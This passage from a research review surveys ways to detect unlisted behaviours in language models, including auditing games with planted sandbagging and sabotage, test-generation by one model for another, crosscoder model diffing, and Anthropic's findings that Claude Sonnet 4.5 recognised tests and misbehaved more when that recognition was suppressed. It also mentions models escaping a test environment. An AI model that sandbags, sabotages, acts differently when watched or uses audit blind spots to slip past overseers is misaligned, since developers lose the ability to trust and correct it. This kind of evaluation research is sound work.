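An AuditBench run succeeds if any one of ten guesses is right, so the other nine can be wrong without changing the result. By the measure chemists use, a successful run could have a false discovery rate of 90%. The true rate may be lower, because several guesses might describe the same behaviour, or a guess might describe a real quirk that Llama had before any were planted. All 56 targets were modified models. The agent was also told that there was something to find and had to submit ten guesses whatever it had seen, so it could never report that a model was clean.

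Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong, are well-known faults of language models. A tester who guessed ten common faults might name one of them without investigating the model. The published success rates don't separate lucky guesses from detection.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Taylor and colleagues' game, in which three of the five models were benign. The makers had given two of the benign models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. In the first round, the searchers put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. They classified one of the five models correctly in that round and two in the next.

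The third benign model, Yew, had no added habits. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing, which made it look like a larger model. The searchers had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a known-harmless reference, yet they put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. The rules barred them from trying to work out which model Yew came from. They also ran out of time in the second round to train Yew, and training it would probably have lowered their suspicion. Among the models in these studies that testers searched without knowing what they were, Yew is the closest to an unmodified one.

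In the first round, the searchers flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones, so in this tiny sample their flags were no help in identifying sandbagging. The test was harsh because the makers chose the distractions to cause false alarms, but real models also have odd habits that could cause them.

Testers did much better in a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, but didn't train them to hide it from auditors. They also included two benign versions. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations. One researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

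The automated report alone clearly exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, summaries of individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage, but the overall summary of the thousands of conversations left it out, and the models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign versions. Petri already had a score for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic, so the audit was designed to measure this danger. In AuditBench, Petri's scenarios often had little to do with the planted behaviour, so those results are a better guide to how it would handle dangers that no one has listed.

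The two games included five benign models in total, and testers wrongly flagged three of them. Five is too few to estimate any method's false alarm rate, and Taylor and colleagues say their experiment gives no statistical guarantees.

### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A planted trait may be easier to find than one that a model acquires in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural trait may be more spread out. Cywiński and colleagues make a similar point about secrets. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained their models to be good at the hidden task, so the ability may be easier to bring out than a natural one. In a small side experiment, models trained to hide the ability from the start needed two to four times as much data to reveal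 it as models trained to hide it afterwards.

Planted traits may also be harder to find than those that arise without being planted. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it, so testers can't catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that decided to underperform through its own reasoning might reveal this there, though it might also adapt to the testers' methods. Anthropic says only that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. On balance, the published arguments suggest that planted traits are easier to find, at least when nobody has worked hard to hide them, but there is little direct evidence.

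A planted behaviour may also be barely present. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour by a standard fixed in advance. If a tester finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find. The main AuditBench results, however, come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

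The same study is one of the few that also tested its method on natural behaviours. Kane and colleagues briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its adjustable values change. A model that already has the tendency picks up the behaviour more easily. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of Alibaba's open models, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of its values free to change, the model's score for such false claims reached 64% of the score that unrestricted training produced. The equivalent figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found.

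This method is again closer to suspect screening, because the tester has to name the behaviour first, but the name doesn't have to be exact. The method detected a planted scepticism towards AI regulation using examples that urged companies to release powerful models quickly, so one entry on a list might also cover some related behaviours that aren't on it.

AuditBench also uncovered a fault that nobody had meant to plant. To check an early version of the test models, the team had a judge model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for odd behaviour other than what had been planted. The only fault it found that the team could reproduce was that some models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models that the team had penalised for confessing. The cause was a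 mistake in the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

The judge model had also flagged other oddities, but each appeared in less than 1% of new samples, and the team concluded that they were probably accidents of sampling. The fault the team confirmed was common and easy to recognise. A real behaviour that occurred once in a thousand answers would have looked much like the oddities the team dismissed.

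## Letting one model invent tests for another

Researchers can't plant a behaviour that nobody has thought of, so some have had a language model invent the tests. It writes thousands of tasks without working from a list, and another model attempts them. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) present ACD, a method that several later ones build on. They hope it can help find "unknown unknowns", things that test writers never think to include.

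### How ACD works

ACD uses one model as the "scientist" and calls the model under test the "subject". The same model can play both roles. The search starts with an archive of only trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and each round adds to it as follows.

1. The program shows the scientist an earlier task and summaries of several others, and asks for a new one that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
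2. The scientist writes a task family, which consists of two examples of one kind of task, instructions for the subject, and computer code to score the answers. If an answer is open-ended, such as a short story, the code sends it to a judge model based on GPT-4o.
3. The program tries the task on the subject and shows the scientist the result. The scientist has up to five rounds of revision to fix mistakes or change the difficulty.
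4. A novelty filter finds the five tasks in the archive whose descriptions are most similar to the new one. GPT-4o then decides whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with those five, and the program discards it if not.
5. The subject attempts the task five times, reasoning step by step, and passes if it succeeds at least three times. The archive keeps the task and the result.

After the last round, software groups similar tasks. The scientist then writes a report on the subject, picking out surprising successes and failures in each group.

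The archive works in the opposite way to a chemist's suspect list, because the scientist model tries to avoid whatever the archive already contains.

### What the searches found

Lu and colleagues ran three searches of 5,000 rounds each. The search with GPT-4o in both roles cost $450, or about nine cents a round.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Groups | Some of the largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
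| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | Logic puzzles, describing images and sensations, composing music |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | Puzzles, historical analysis, describing images and sensations |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | Ethics and neuroscience, quantum biology, AI-driven music |

GPT-4o passed about 89% of the tasks it had set itself, but it failed some very easy ones. For example, when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

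Yet GPT-4o solved a variant of Einstein's riddle, a famous logic puzzle, with 17 clues about five neighbours and their houses, drinks and pets. Lu and colleagues could not find the variant online, but it has the same answer as the famous version (the German keeps the fish), so GPT-4o may have partly remembered it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result shows what current models can do.

### How far to trust the grading

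Lu and colleagues hired people who had experience with language models to check a sample of the tasks and answers from the search in which GPT-4o both invented the tasks and attempted them. These reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and the automatic grading agreed with their judgments at an F1 score of 0.86.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of answers accepted by the automatic grading that people also accepted. Recall is the share of answers accepted by people that the automatic grading also accepted. Then

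$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For example, a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.90 give an F1 of about 0.86. A perfect score is 1, and a low value of either measure lowers the score.

A judge can get a high F1 score simply because most answers are correct. If people accepted 80% of all answers, a judge that accepted everything would score 0.89. Lu and colleagues call their F1 graphs "class-balanced", so the 0.86 may already be corrected for this.

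Human and automatic grades agreed less on the tasks that people rated very difficult. As tasks got harder, people accepted far fewer answers, while the automatic pass rate hardly changed. The automatic grading was probably too generous with hard tasks, but the people may have been wrong too. They had at most two minutes per task, even for the "very difficult" ones, which needed highly specialised knowledge or complex reasoning. Neither they nor the judge model would reliably tell whether an unfamiliar and dangerous-looking answer was correct.

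The results by subject also suggest that the grading was lenient. GPT-4o passed every task in the groups on legal texts, recipes, metaphors and social dialogue, but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. It may be better at contracts than at mathematics, but flaws in a contract are also harder to spot than a wrong number.

Even one of the successes that Lu and colleagues present as surprising looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object given its front, side and top views. It described a square pyramid standing on its base, 3 units high from base to tip but 5 units high in total, which is impossible. The views suggest a block with a pyramid on top.

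*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (November 2026) uses a separate verifier model as a second check against false findings. The verifier receives each claimed behaviour without the reasoning or records behind it, and must write tests that could disprove the claim as well as support it. The verifier may not simply tell the tested model to show the behaviour, unless the claim is about what the model does on request. This should remove claims that can't be reproduced, but it helps less when the verifier can't tell whether an answer is right.

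### What it means that tasks were still new

After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, about 20% of proposed tasks still passed the novelty filter, which suggests that the next proposal had about the same chance of being new. Lu and colleagues infer that ACD had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. That is probably true, but the 20% rate doesn't show that the search was still finding unfamiliar capabilities. Avestimehr and colleagues warned that a generator can keep producing varied candidates without finding much.

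*QD-Rec* (2026) provides some evidence of how this can happen. It describes a search for recommendations that also uses a language model to decide whether each entry is new. The archive kept growing, but the average difference between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because the model compared each entry only with its nearest neighbours, so it accepted entries that differed from those neighbours but fell within the range the archive already covered. If ACD behaves the same way, many of its late discoveries fill gaps between earlier ones.

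Lu and colleagues also ran three shorter searches of 500 rounds, each with a different random start, and found similar tasks each time. They take this as a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But the three main searches suggest that the signature depends at least as much on the scientist. The broad categories stayed similar when Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, replaced GPT-4o as the subject, but changed a good deal when Claude replaced GPT-4o as the scientist. Nine of the 46 groups in Claude's search had "quantum" in their names. The results of the Danube trial also depended on which laboratory was searching.

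Claude added a new task in 57% of its rounds and GPT-4o in 27%, with GPT-4o running the novelty filter in both cases. Claude may have explored a wider range of abilities. GPT-4o may also have classed unusual combinations, such as quantum-inspired music, as new even when they didn't test a new ability. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models together, which should widen the search, though models trained on similar text may miss many of the same abilities.

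### Can it reach unknown unknowns?

The scientist model is limited to tests it can think of, but these might include some that human testers would miss. It also doesn't need to have read about the model it is testing. Lu and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B came out after GPT-4o's training data ended, so its failures were new to GPT-4o, although people already knew that small models fail in such ways.

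*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is more encouraging about what models can think of. It gave language models descriptions of odd behaviours whose causes researchers had already found, such as answering an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour and every model tried, the known cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But these models were given the odd behaviour to explain, whereas ACD's scientist has to find it first.

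The problem is worse when the subject model is more capable than the scientist model. The scientist has to write the scoring code as well as the task, and it can't easily grade an ability it lacks. Some results are easy to check even when they are hard to produce, such as a program that can be run against tests, but new scientific ideas usually aren't. Lu and colleagues expect reasoning models, which were new at the time, to do much better in the scientist role.

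ACD also covers only part of what a model can do. The published tasks were all single exchanges in text, and Lu and colleagues limited each response to 1,000 tokens, or perhaps 750 words. They told the scientist model not to use the internet or the file system. These limits made the experiments safer but excluded the long tasks with tools that now make up much of AI agents' work. Such a search could not have revealed that OpenAI's models would break out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

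Someone also has to notice the surprises, or a dangerous ability could appear in the archive without anyone recognising it. The people Lu and colleagues hired judged 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be a useful filter. Lu and colleagues also asked a model to predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes picked trivial successes and missed failures that Lu and colleagues found striking. They ended up choosing the examples by hand.

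The paper does not report a severe hazard among the discovered tasks, and none of the 98 groups from the three main searches has a name that describes one. The closest are a group of 43 tasks on synthetic biology and ethical design, and a group of 28 on designing and analysing cryptographic systems. A name only summarises a group, so a group could still contain a more worrying task than its name suggests.

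This is very weak evidence that the subjects had no dangerous capabilities. The instructions asked for surprising tasks, not dangerous ones, and both scientists were commercial models whose safety training may have steered them away from dangerous topics. Lu and colleagues' example of a safety benefit, that ACD might reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, is hypothetical.

They recommend that developers use ACD to supplement existing safety tests, not replace them. An earlier version, *Beyond Benchmarking*, was more ambitious and explored whether it was possible to "entirely remove the manual component" of evaluation. The recommendation is sensible because an extra search that costs a few hundred dollars can be worth running even if it doesn't find everything. It is less reassuring about dangers no one has listed, because if ACD misses one, the existing tests don't cover it either.

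### Later methods

Most of the later methods either search openly or look for harm, but not both.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) also uses a scientist model to test a subject model, but starts from a chosen field. The scientist model divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, and wrote 8,529 tasks. Testing every capability is expensive, so the method can test a few, predict the scores of the rest, and then test whichever capability would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. It doesn't need a list of harms. But its predictions rely on related capabilities having similar scores, so it could miss a model that was unexpectedly good at one narrow thing.

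Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from questions in five ordinary benchmarks and search for ones that a model gets wrong. Their program either moves to a new topic or varies a question it has already tried. It chooses which earlier question to build on by giving each candidate the score

$$\text{failure rate} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $n$ is how often the program has already built on that question, $N$ is the same count for the question it came from, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to exploration. The program therefore favours questions that have led to many failures or that it has seldom tried.

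The 12 models tested got between 31% and 90% of ProbeLLM's new questions wrong, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. The questions cost less than ten cents each on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes on the original benchmarks formed two groups, while those found by ProbeLLM formed eleven. But the method accepts only questions with a checkable answer, and it directs the search towards what a model does badly. The search would therefore tend to move away from dangerous capabilities, which are things a model does well.

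*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) also extends ACD. Its system invents tasks and creates new models by merging existing ones, then keeps models that can do different things. A group's score is the share of benchmark questions that at least one of its models answers correctly. On average, groups of eight small models scored about 10% higher than one large model from the same family, and about 2% higher than eight attempts by a single ordinary small model. The system doesn't use a list of harms, but its purpose is to build more capable models, not to test them for danger.

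*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) comes closest to combining an open search with a concern for harm. It generates many tasks that an AI agent could carry out with its tools, in different user scenarios, and finds some unsafe patterns that existing safety tests miss. But its task generation is largely "open-loop", meaning that what it finds doesn't guide which tasks it generates next.

The remaining methods start from a harm or behaviour that someone has already named. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) describes an earlier method, Rainbow Teaming, which searches a grid of predefined descriptions for varied prompts that make a model misbehave. In *Bloom*, by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), a researcher specifies one behaviour, and the system generates scenarios to measure how often and how severely it appears. They published results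 for four behaviours in 16 models. Petri covers more behaviours at once, but Anthropic notes that users supply the scenarios.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (July 2026) uses a list of risks that can grow. A model reads public research on agent safety and arranges the risks it finds in a tree. It then looks for branches with few risks and for unfamiliar terms, and searches the literature again to fill them in. Chemists extend their suspect lists in a similar way. Other parts of the system turn the risks into tests, run them in an isolated environment, and check what the agent did. The tree can include a danger that a team of testers has never heard of, as long as someone has written about it.

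## Comparing two models to find what differs

To review a new version of a program without rereading all of it, programmers run a tool called a diff, which shows the lines that changed. Model diffing applies this idea to AI by comparing two models. Training changes billions of numbers at once, and comparing them one by one wouldn't help because nobody can read their meaning directly. Researchers instead compare what the models write, or what happens inside them as they process text. This requires no list of dangers, because anything new in a model should show up as a difference from an older or different model that lacks it.

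Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing models could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. Their suggestion is speculative, but a change that affects many ordinary answers is probably the easiest kind to catch.

### Comparing what the models write

Anyone who can send messages to two models can compare their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two automated ways to do this. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They did not pick prompts to bring out any particular difference.

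In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists how they differ. Software groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The team discarded a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model.

The other method gives both models' answers to a third model, the reader, and records which of the reader's features become active. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that appears to stand for one concept. If a feature for tables is active on many more of one model's answers than the other's, that model probably uses more tables. A language model then turns the largest differences in feature activity into hypotheses about how the two models differ. The features belong to the reader, so this method also compares only the two models' outputs.

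Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge model was given a hypothesis and both models' answers, but was not told which model the hypothesis was about. It chose the answer that fit the hypothesis better, or chose neither. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers. Its accuracy is the share of those chosen answers that came from the expected model, so guessing would give about 50%.

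Earlier work had combined the two measures in a single score, equivalent to

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

A difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Someone looking for dangers would usually care much more about the rare but clear difference, which is a good reason to report the two measures separately.

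### One planted behaviour found and one missed

The team first compared Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a copy that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too, and both methods found this tendency. The simpler method's hypothesis was that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. It had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 new prompts, and an accuracy of 100%. The feature method's hypothesis was broader and also covered overconfident advice that goes against common practice. It had a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%.

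This is a good result, because the search was not set up to look for bad advice and a person who read 20 pairs of answers could easily have missed the tendency. But the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 496, so even a careless tester would have noticed that something had changed.

Both methods failed on a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume its user is a woman, one of the secrets they had planted. The methods detected that the copy gave shorter and more repetitive answers, and the simpler one also detected invented facts. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

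Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The copy did assume the user was a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But a language model classified only 57 of the 1,000 everyday prompts as good opportunities to make that assumption. The team sampled 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Both models assumed the user was a woman in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

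The judge model was also inconsistent. It classified the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one travel tip, but as general advice in a nearly identical tip. Still, the main problem was that the behaviour hardly appeared in the answers, so a better judge couldn't have found it there. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that had no planted differences. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The newer preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The team confirmed both changes with direct counts. The hypotheses for this pair were less accurate on average, at 63% for the simpler method and 72% for the feature method, compared with over 87% for the specially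 trained copies. Differences between ordinary versions may be subtler than planted ones, and lists of them may contain more mistakes.

None of these formatting changes is dangerous, and three judge models gave the hypothesis about tables the lowest score for interest. The comparison shows that the methods can find natural differences, but not how many they miss, because the scoring covers only hypotheses that a method has produced. Kempf and colleagues therefore don't consider the methods ready to serve as a safety audit by themselves.

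### Separating a model's internal activity into features

Comparing the models' internals can in principle reveal a difference that their answers don't show, but the internal activity is hard to read. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In one of the small models that Jiralerspong and Bricken studied, the list has 4,096 entries. A single number usually has no clear meaning. Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across many of the numbers, and that models represent more concepts than the list has numbers by letting the patterns overlap.

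A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that list:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d_1$ is the direction of the first feature, and $f_1$ is how active that feature is. Training rewards the network for rebuilding $x$ accurately but lets only a few features be active at once. The network therefore does best if each feature stands for something that recurs in text, such as legal deadlines or winter storms. Nobody chooses these concepts in advance, so a person or a language model has to work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active.

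A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model:

$$x^A \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

If $d_i^B$ is almost zero, feature $i$ helps rebuild only model A's activations, so it may represent something that model B lacks or represents differently. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for model diffing. Researchers have mostly used them to compare a model with a further-trained copy of itself.

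Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on models with different designs, which matters because a new model is often built differently from the last one. Such models may also split text into different tokens. One might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so the researchers first had to match the corresponding stretches of text. The matching worked for about 99% of the samples they checked.

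An ordinary crosscoder also tends to miss the differences that testers want to find. A feature that both models use reduces the error for both, so training favours shared features over features of one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the list of features beforehand, reserving 5% for each model and leaving 90% shared. A feature reserved for model A can't help to rebuild model B's activations, so using it for something both models share wouldn't reduce the error for both.

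### More true differences and more false ones

To measure how well this works, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a case with known answers, like the EPA's mixtures of known content. They generated activations for two imaginary models from 2,048 artificial concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the models. A concept counted as found if some feature's direction closely matched it.

The crosscoder with reserved features found more of the 102 concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or an earlier improved version. Its advantage was greatest when it had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably normal with a real model. But it also usually produced more false differences. Some were concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept.

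Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off. They argue that missing an important feature in a safety audit is worse than flagging a spurious one, and that later checks can remove the spurious ones. That is reasonable as long as someone can check everything the search flags, but their comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B flagged far too much to check by hand.

| Features | Reserved for Qwen | Reserved for Llama |
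|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active on some text | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also with a description that predicts when they are active | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as possibly harmful or important | 251 | 351 |
| Flagged, about violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Flagged, about hacking and security | 51 | 35 |
| Presented as main finds | 4 | 1 |

More than 9,000 features passed the automatic quality checks, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 decide which ones looked important. Its instructions listed kinds of harm, including censorship, deception, security weaknesses and dangerous medical advice, and ended with a catch-all for any other concerning pattern. The crosscoder had found the features without such a list, but Claude's selection determined which ones people would look at. An unfamiliar danger could get through only under the catch-all, and only if Claude saw something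 concerning in the passages where the feature was active.

Nobody knows the false discovery rate among the differences reported for the real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive to one model don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by other tests.

### What the reserved features stood for

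The clearest feature reserved for Qwen concerned political dissent and human rights in China. The researchers tested it by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in a model's activations while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests. When they added the feature, it wrote something close to government propaganda, and when they subtracted it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Other features reserved for Qwen concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama, the researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism, and adding it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

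They repeated the steering on 30 prompts for each of the two main political features and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. The researchers also trained a separate mapping between the two models' activations, used it to transfer each feature to the other model, and checked whether the feature had the same effect there. All the political features received the highest possible score for being exclusive to one model.

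A feature may get that score even when both models know about its subject. In a random sample of features with the same top score, one of Llama's stood for descriptions of hiking trails and one of Qwen's for leap years and calendars. Presumably both models know about both subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive feature shows that a model represents something in its own way, not that the other model lacks the concept.

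The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. They found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. When they added this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they subtracted it, the model tried to write out copyrighted texts but mostly made them up, so removing the feature stopped the refusals without making the model able to recite the texts.

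Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism. The mechanism is their study's best example of finding something nobody was looking for. It is a modest example, because a tester who asked both models for song lyrics would probably have noticed the difference.

The results also varied between runs. When the researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times from different random starts, the main feature for Chinese politics appeared every time. The features for Taiwan, Hong Kong, Chinese lending and American exceptionalism each appeared in two of the three runs, and one about the South China Sea appeared only in the second. A single run can therefore miss differences that the same method can find in another run.

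### Features about hacking and dangerous materials

The flagged features on hacking and physical harm sound more relevant to dangerous capabilities than the political ones, but many of them had a close counterpart among the features reserved for the other model. For example, Qwen had a feature for text about security threats and hacking techniques, and Llama had one for instructions on exploiting software weaknesses. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that many of these are probably false positives, since a concept that both models have should have been among the shared features.

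A few features had no known counterpart. One feature reserved for Qwen represented instructions for making dangerous chemicals or explosives. The researchers found no match among Llama's reserved features, though there may have been one among the features the models share. They report that both models refuse such requests in similar ways, and suggest that the models may do so through different internal mechanisms.

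This explanation is plausible, but the *FUSE* results suggest that similar refusals don't show that two models have similar knowledge. Even if the feature is real, it shows only that Qwen recognises a kind of text. Someone would have to test both models directly to learn whether Qwen knows more about the subject, and Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report such a test.

### How a developer has used comparisons

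Anthropic has used model diffing on its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) compares versions of the model from different stages of training as they read scenarios that test for misbehaviour. Four of the features that were more active in later versions concerned fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. This suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests.

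The company also exaggerated the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a score. Anthropic combined the two models' scores as

$$\text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old}),$$

so that $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model and $\alpha = 1$ doubles its distance from the old one. The exaggerated model announced more often, and often earlier, that it was in a test. It was also blunter, and sometimes began a reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". In principle, this technique can make a rare behaviour common enough to notice.

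Anthropic then suppressed the features and several related directions to see whether recognising tests affected how the model behaved. In 100 scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, more than 80% of the unmodified model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test, and none showed misbehaviour. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply due to disrupting the model. Without any suppression, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

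This may be the most useful published result of such a comparison for safety, because it gives a reason to distrust some of the model's good test results. Anthropic recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release. But people had already noticed the model saying that it was being tested, so the comparison mainly helped explain a known behaviour. And although the search had no list of features to look for, its scenarios came from existing tests for known kinds of misbehaviour.

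The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, describes "unsupervised model diffing". Staff inspected the ten features that had increased most between stages of training, and made a similar list of those that had decreased most. On a test involving blackmail, a feature for storytelling had risen and one for refusing harmful instructions had fallen. Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear, but mentions that the model may have come to treat the scenarios as stories or role play.

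In the same document, the company bases its judgements about dangerous capabilities on other evidence, mostly fixed tests with thresholds and expert assessments. One of these experts did compare models, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, produced some creative ideas for biological threats that the expert found credible. The expert was looking for exactly that danger, so the comparison covered one that was already listed.

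Anthropic's later system cards give less detail on open-ended comparison. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions sparse autoencoder features among several practical tools for assessing the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on measures such as flattery and invented facts. Sonnet 5 did better on both, but slightly more of its replies were too discouraging or moralising. Like other fixed tests, these measures can't reveal differences they don't cover.

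### What a comparison can't show

Comparing two models does not reveal a dangerous capability that both have to the same degree. Chemists who compare samples likewise miss a pollutant that is equally common in all of them. Shared dangers are likely because companies train their models on much the same kind of text. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people already understand the predecessor.

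Everyday prompts also rarely touch hazardous knowledge. A difference that shows up on one prompt in 10,000 will probably not appear among 1,000 random prompts, and if it does, a single odd answer will probably not be enough to form a group of similar differences. And if both models refuse a dangerous request, their answers may look alike even though one knows far more than the other. Kempf and colleagues note that testers can choose prompts to suit the behaviour they are interested in, but this requires knowing roughly what to look for. Their comparisons also used single answers, not long tasks carried out with tools. (Hodoscope, a separate tool, compares records of what AI agents did.)

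Looking inside the models avoids some of these problems but introduces other errors. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) describe artefacts in how often crosscoder features are active. They avoided these by training a sparse autoencoder on the difference between two models' activations, and found many more features specific to the chat model. This method requires subtracting one model's activations from the other's, which is simple for two versions of one model but not for models with different designs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared models that use their whole network for every token with models that use only part of it, and concluded that crosscoders need significant further work to capture such differences.

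As in other experiments with planted behaviours, success may make these methods look better than they are. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used simple tools to identify the subject of narrow training from a model's activations. Ordinary crosscoders are not always reliable even for narrow training, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a version designed to handle it better.

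None of these open-ended comparisons revealed a dangerous capability. They found political leanings, refusals, harmful advice, signs that a model recognises tests, and changes in formatting, all of which concern propensity or style. None measured whether one model could do something harmful that the other couldn't. Jiralerspong and Bricken intend their method to show where people should look more closely, so a suspicious feature could lead to such a measurement. Someone would then have to write a test for that particular danger and know enough about it to judge the answers.

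## Surprises found in records of use and in incidents

Testers who compare two models usually choose the prompts themselves. Developers and researchers can also look for unexpected behaviour in their huge records of what models did on other people's tasks, which include test runs, training runs and millions of conversations with users. Sometimes people search the records only after an incident, to find out what happened.

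### Odd actions in agents' records

An AI agent carries out a task in many small actions, such as opening a file or running a program, so the transcript of one run can be very long. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps a person find strange behaviour among thousands of these actions without having to define "strange" in advance. The tool needs at least two groups of records, such as runs by different models on the same test.

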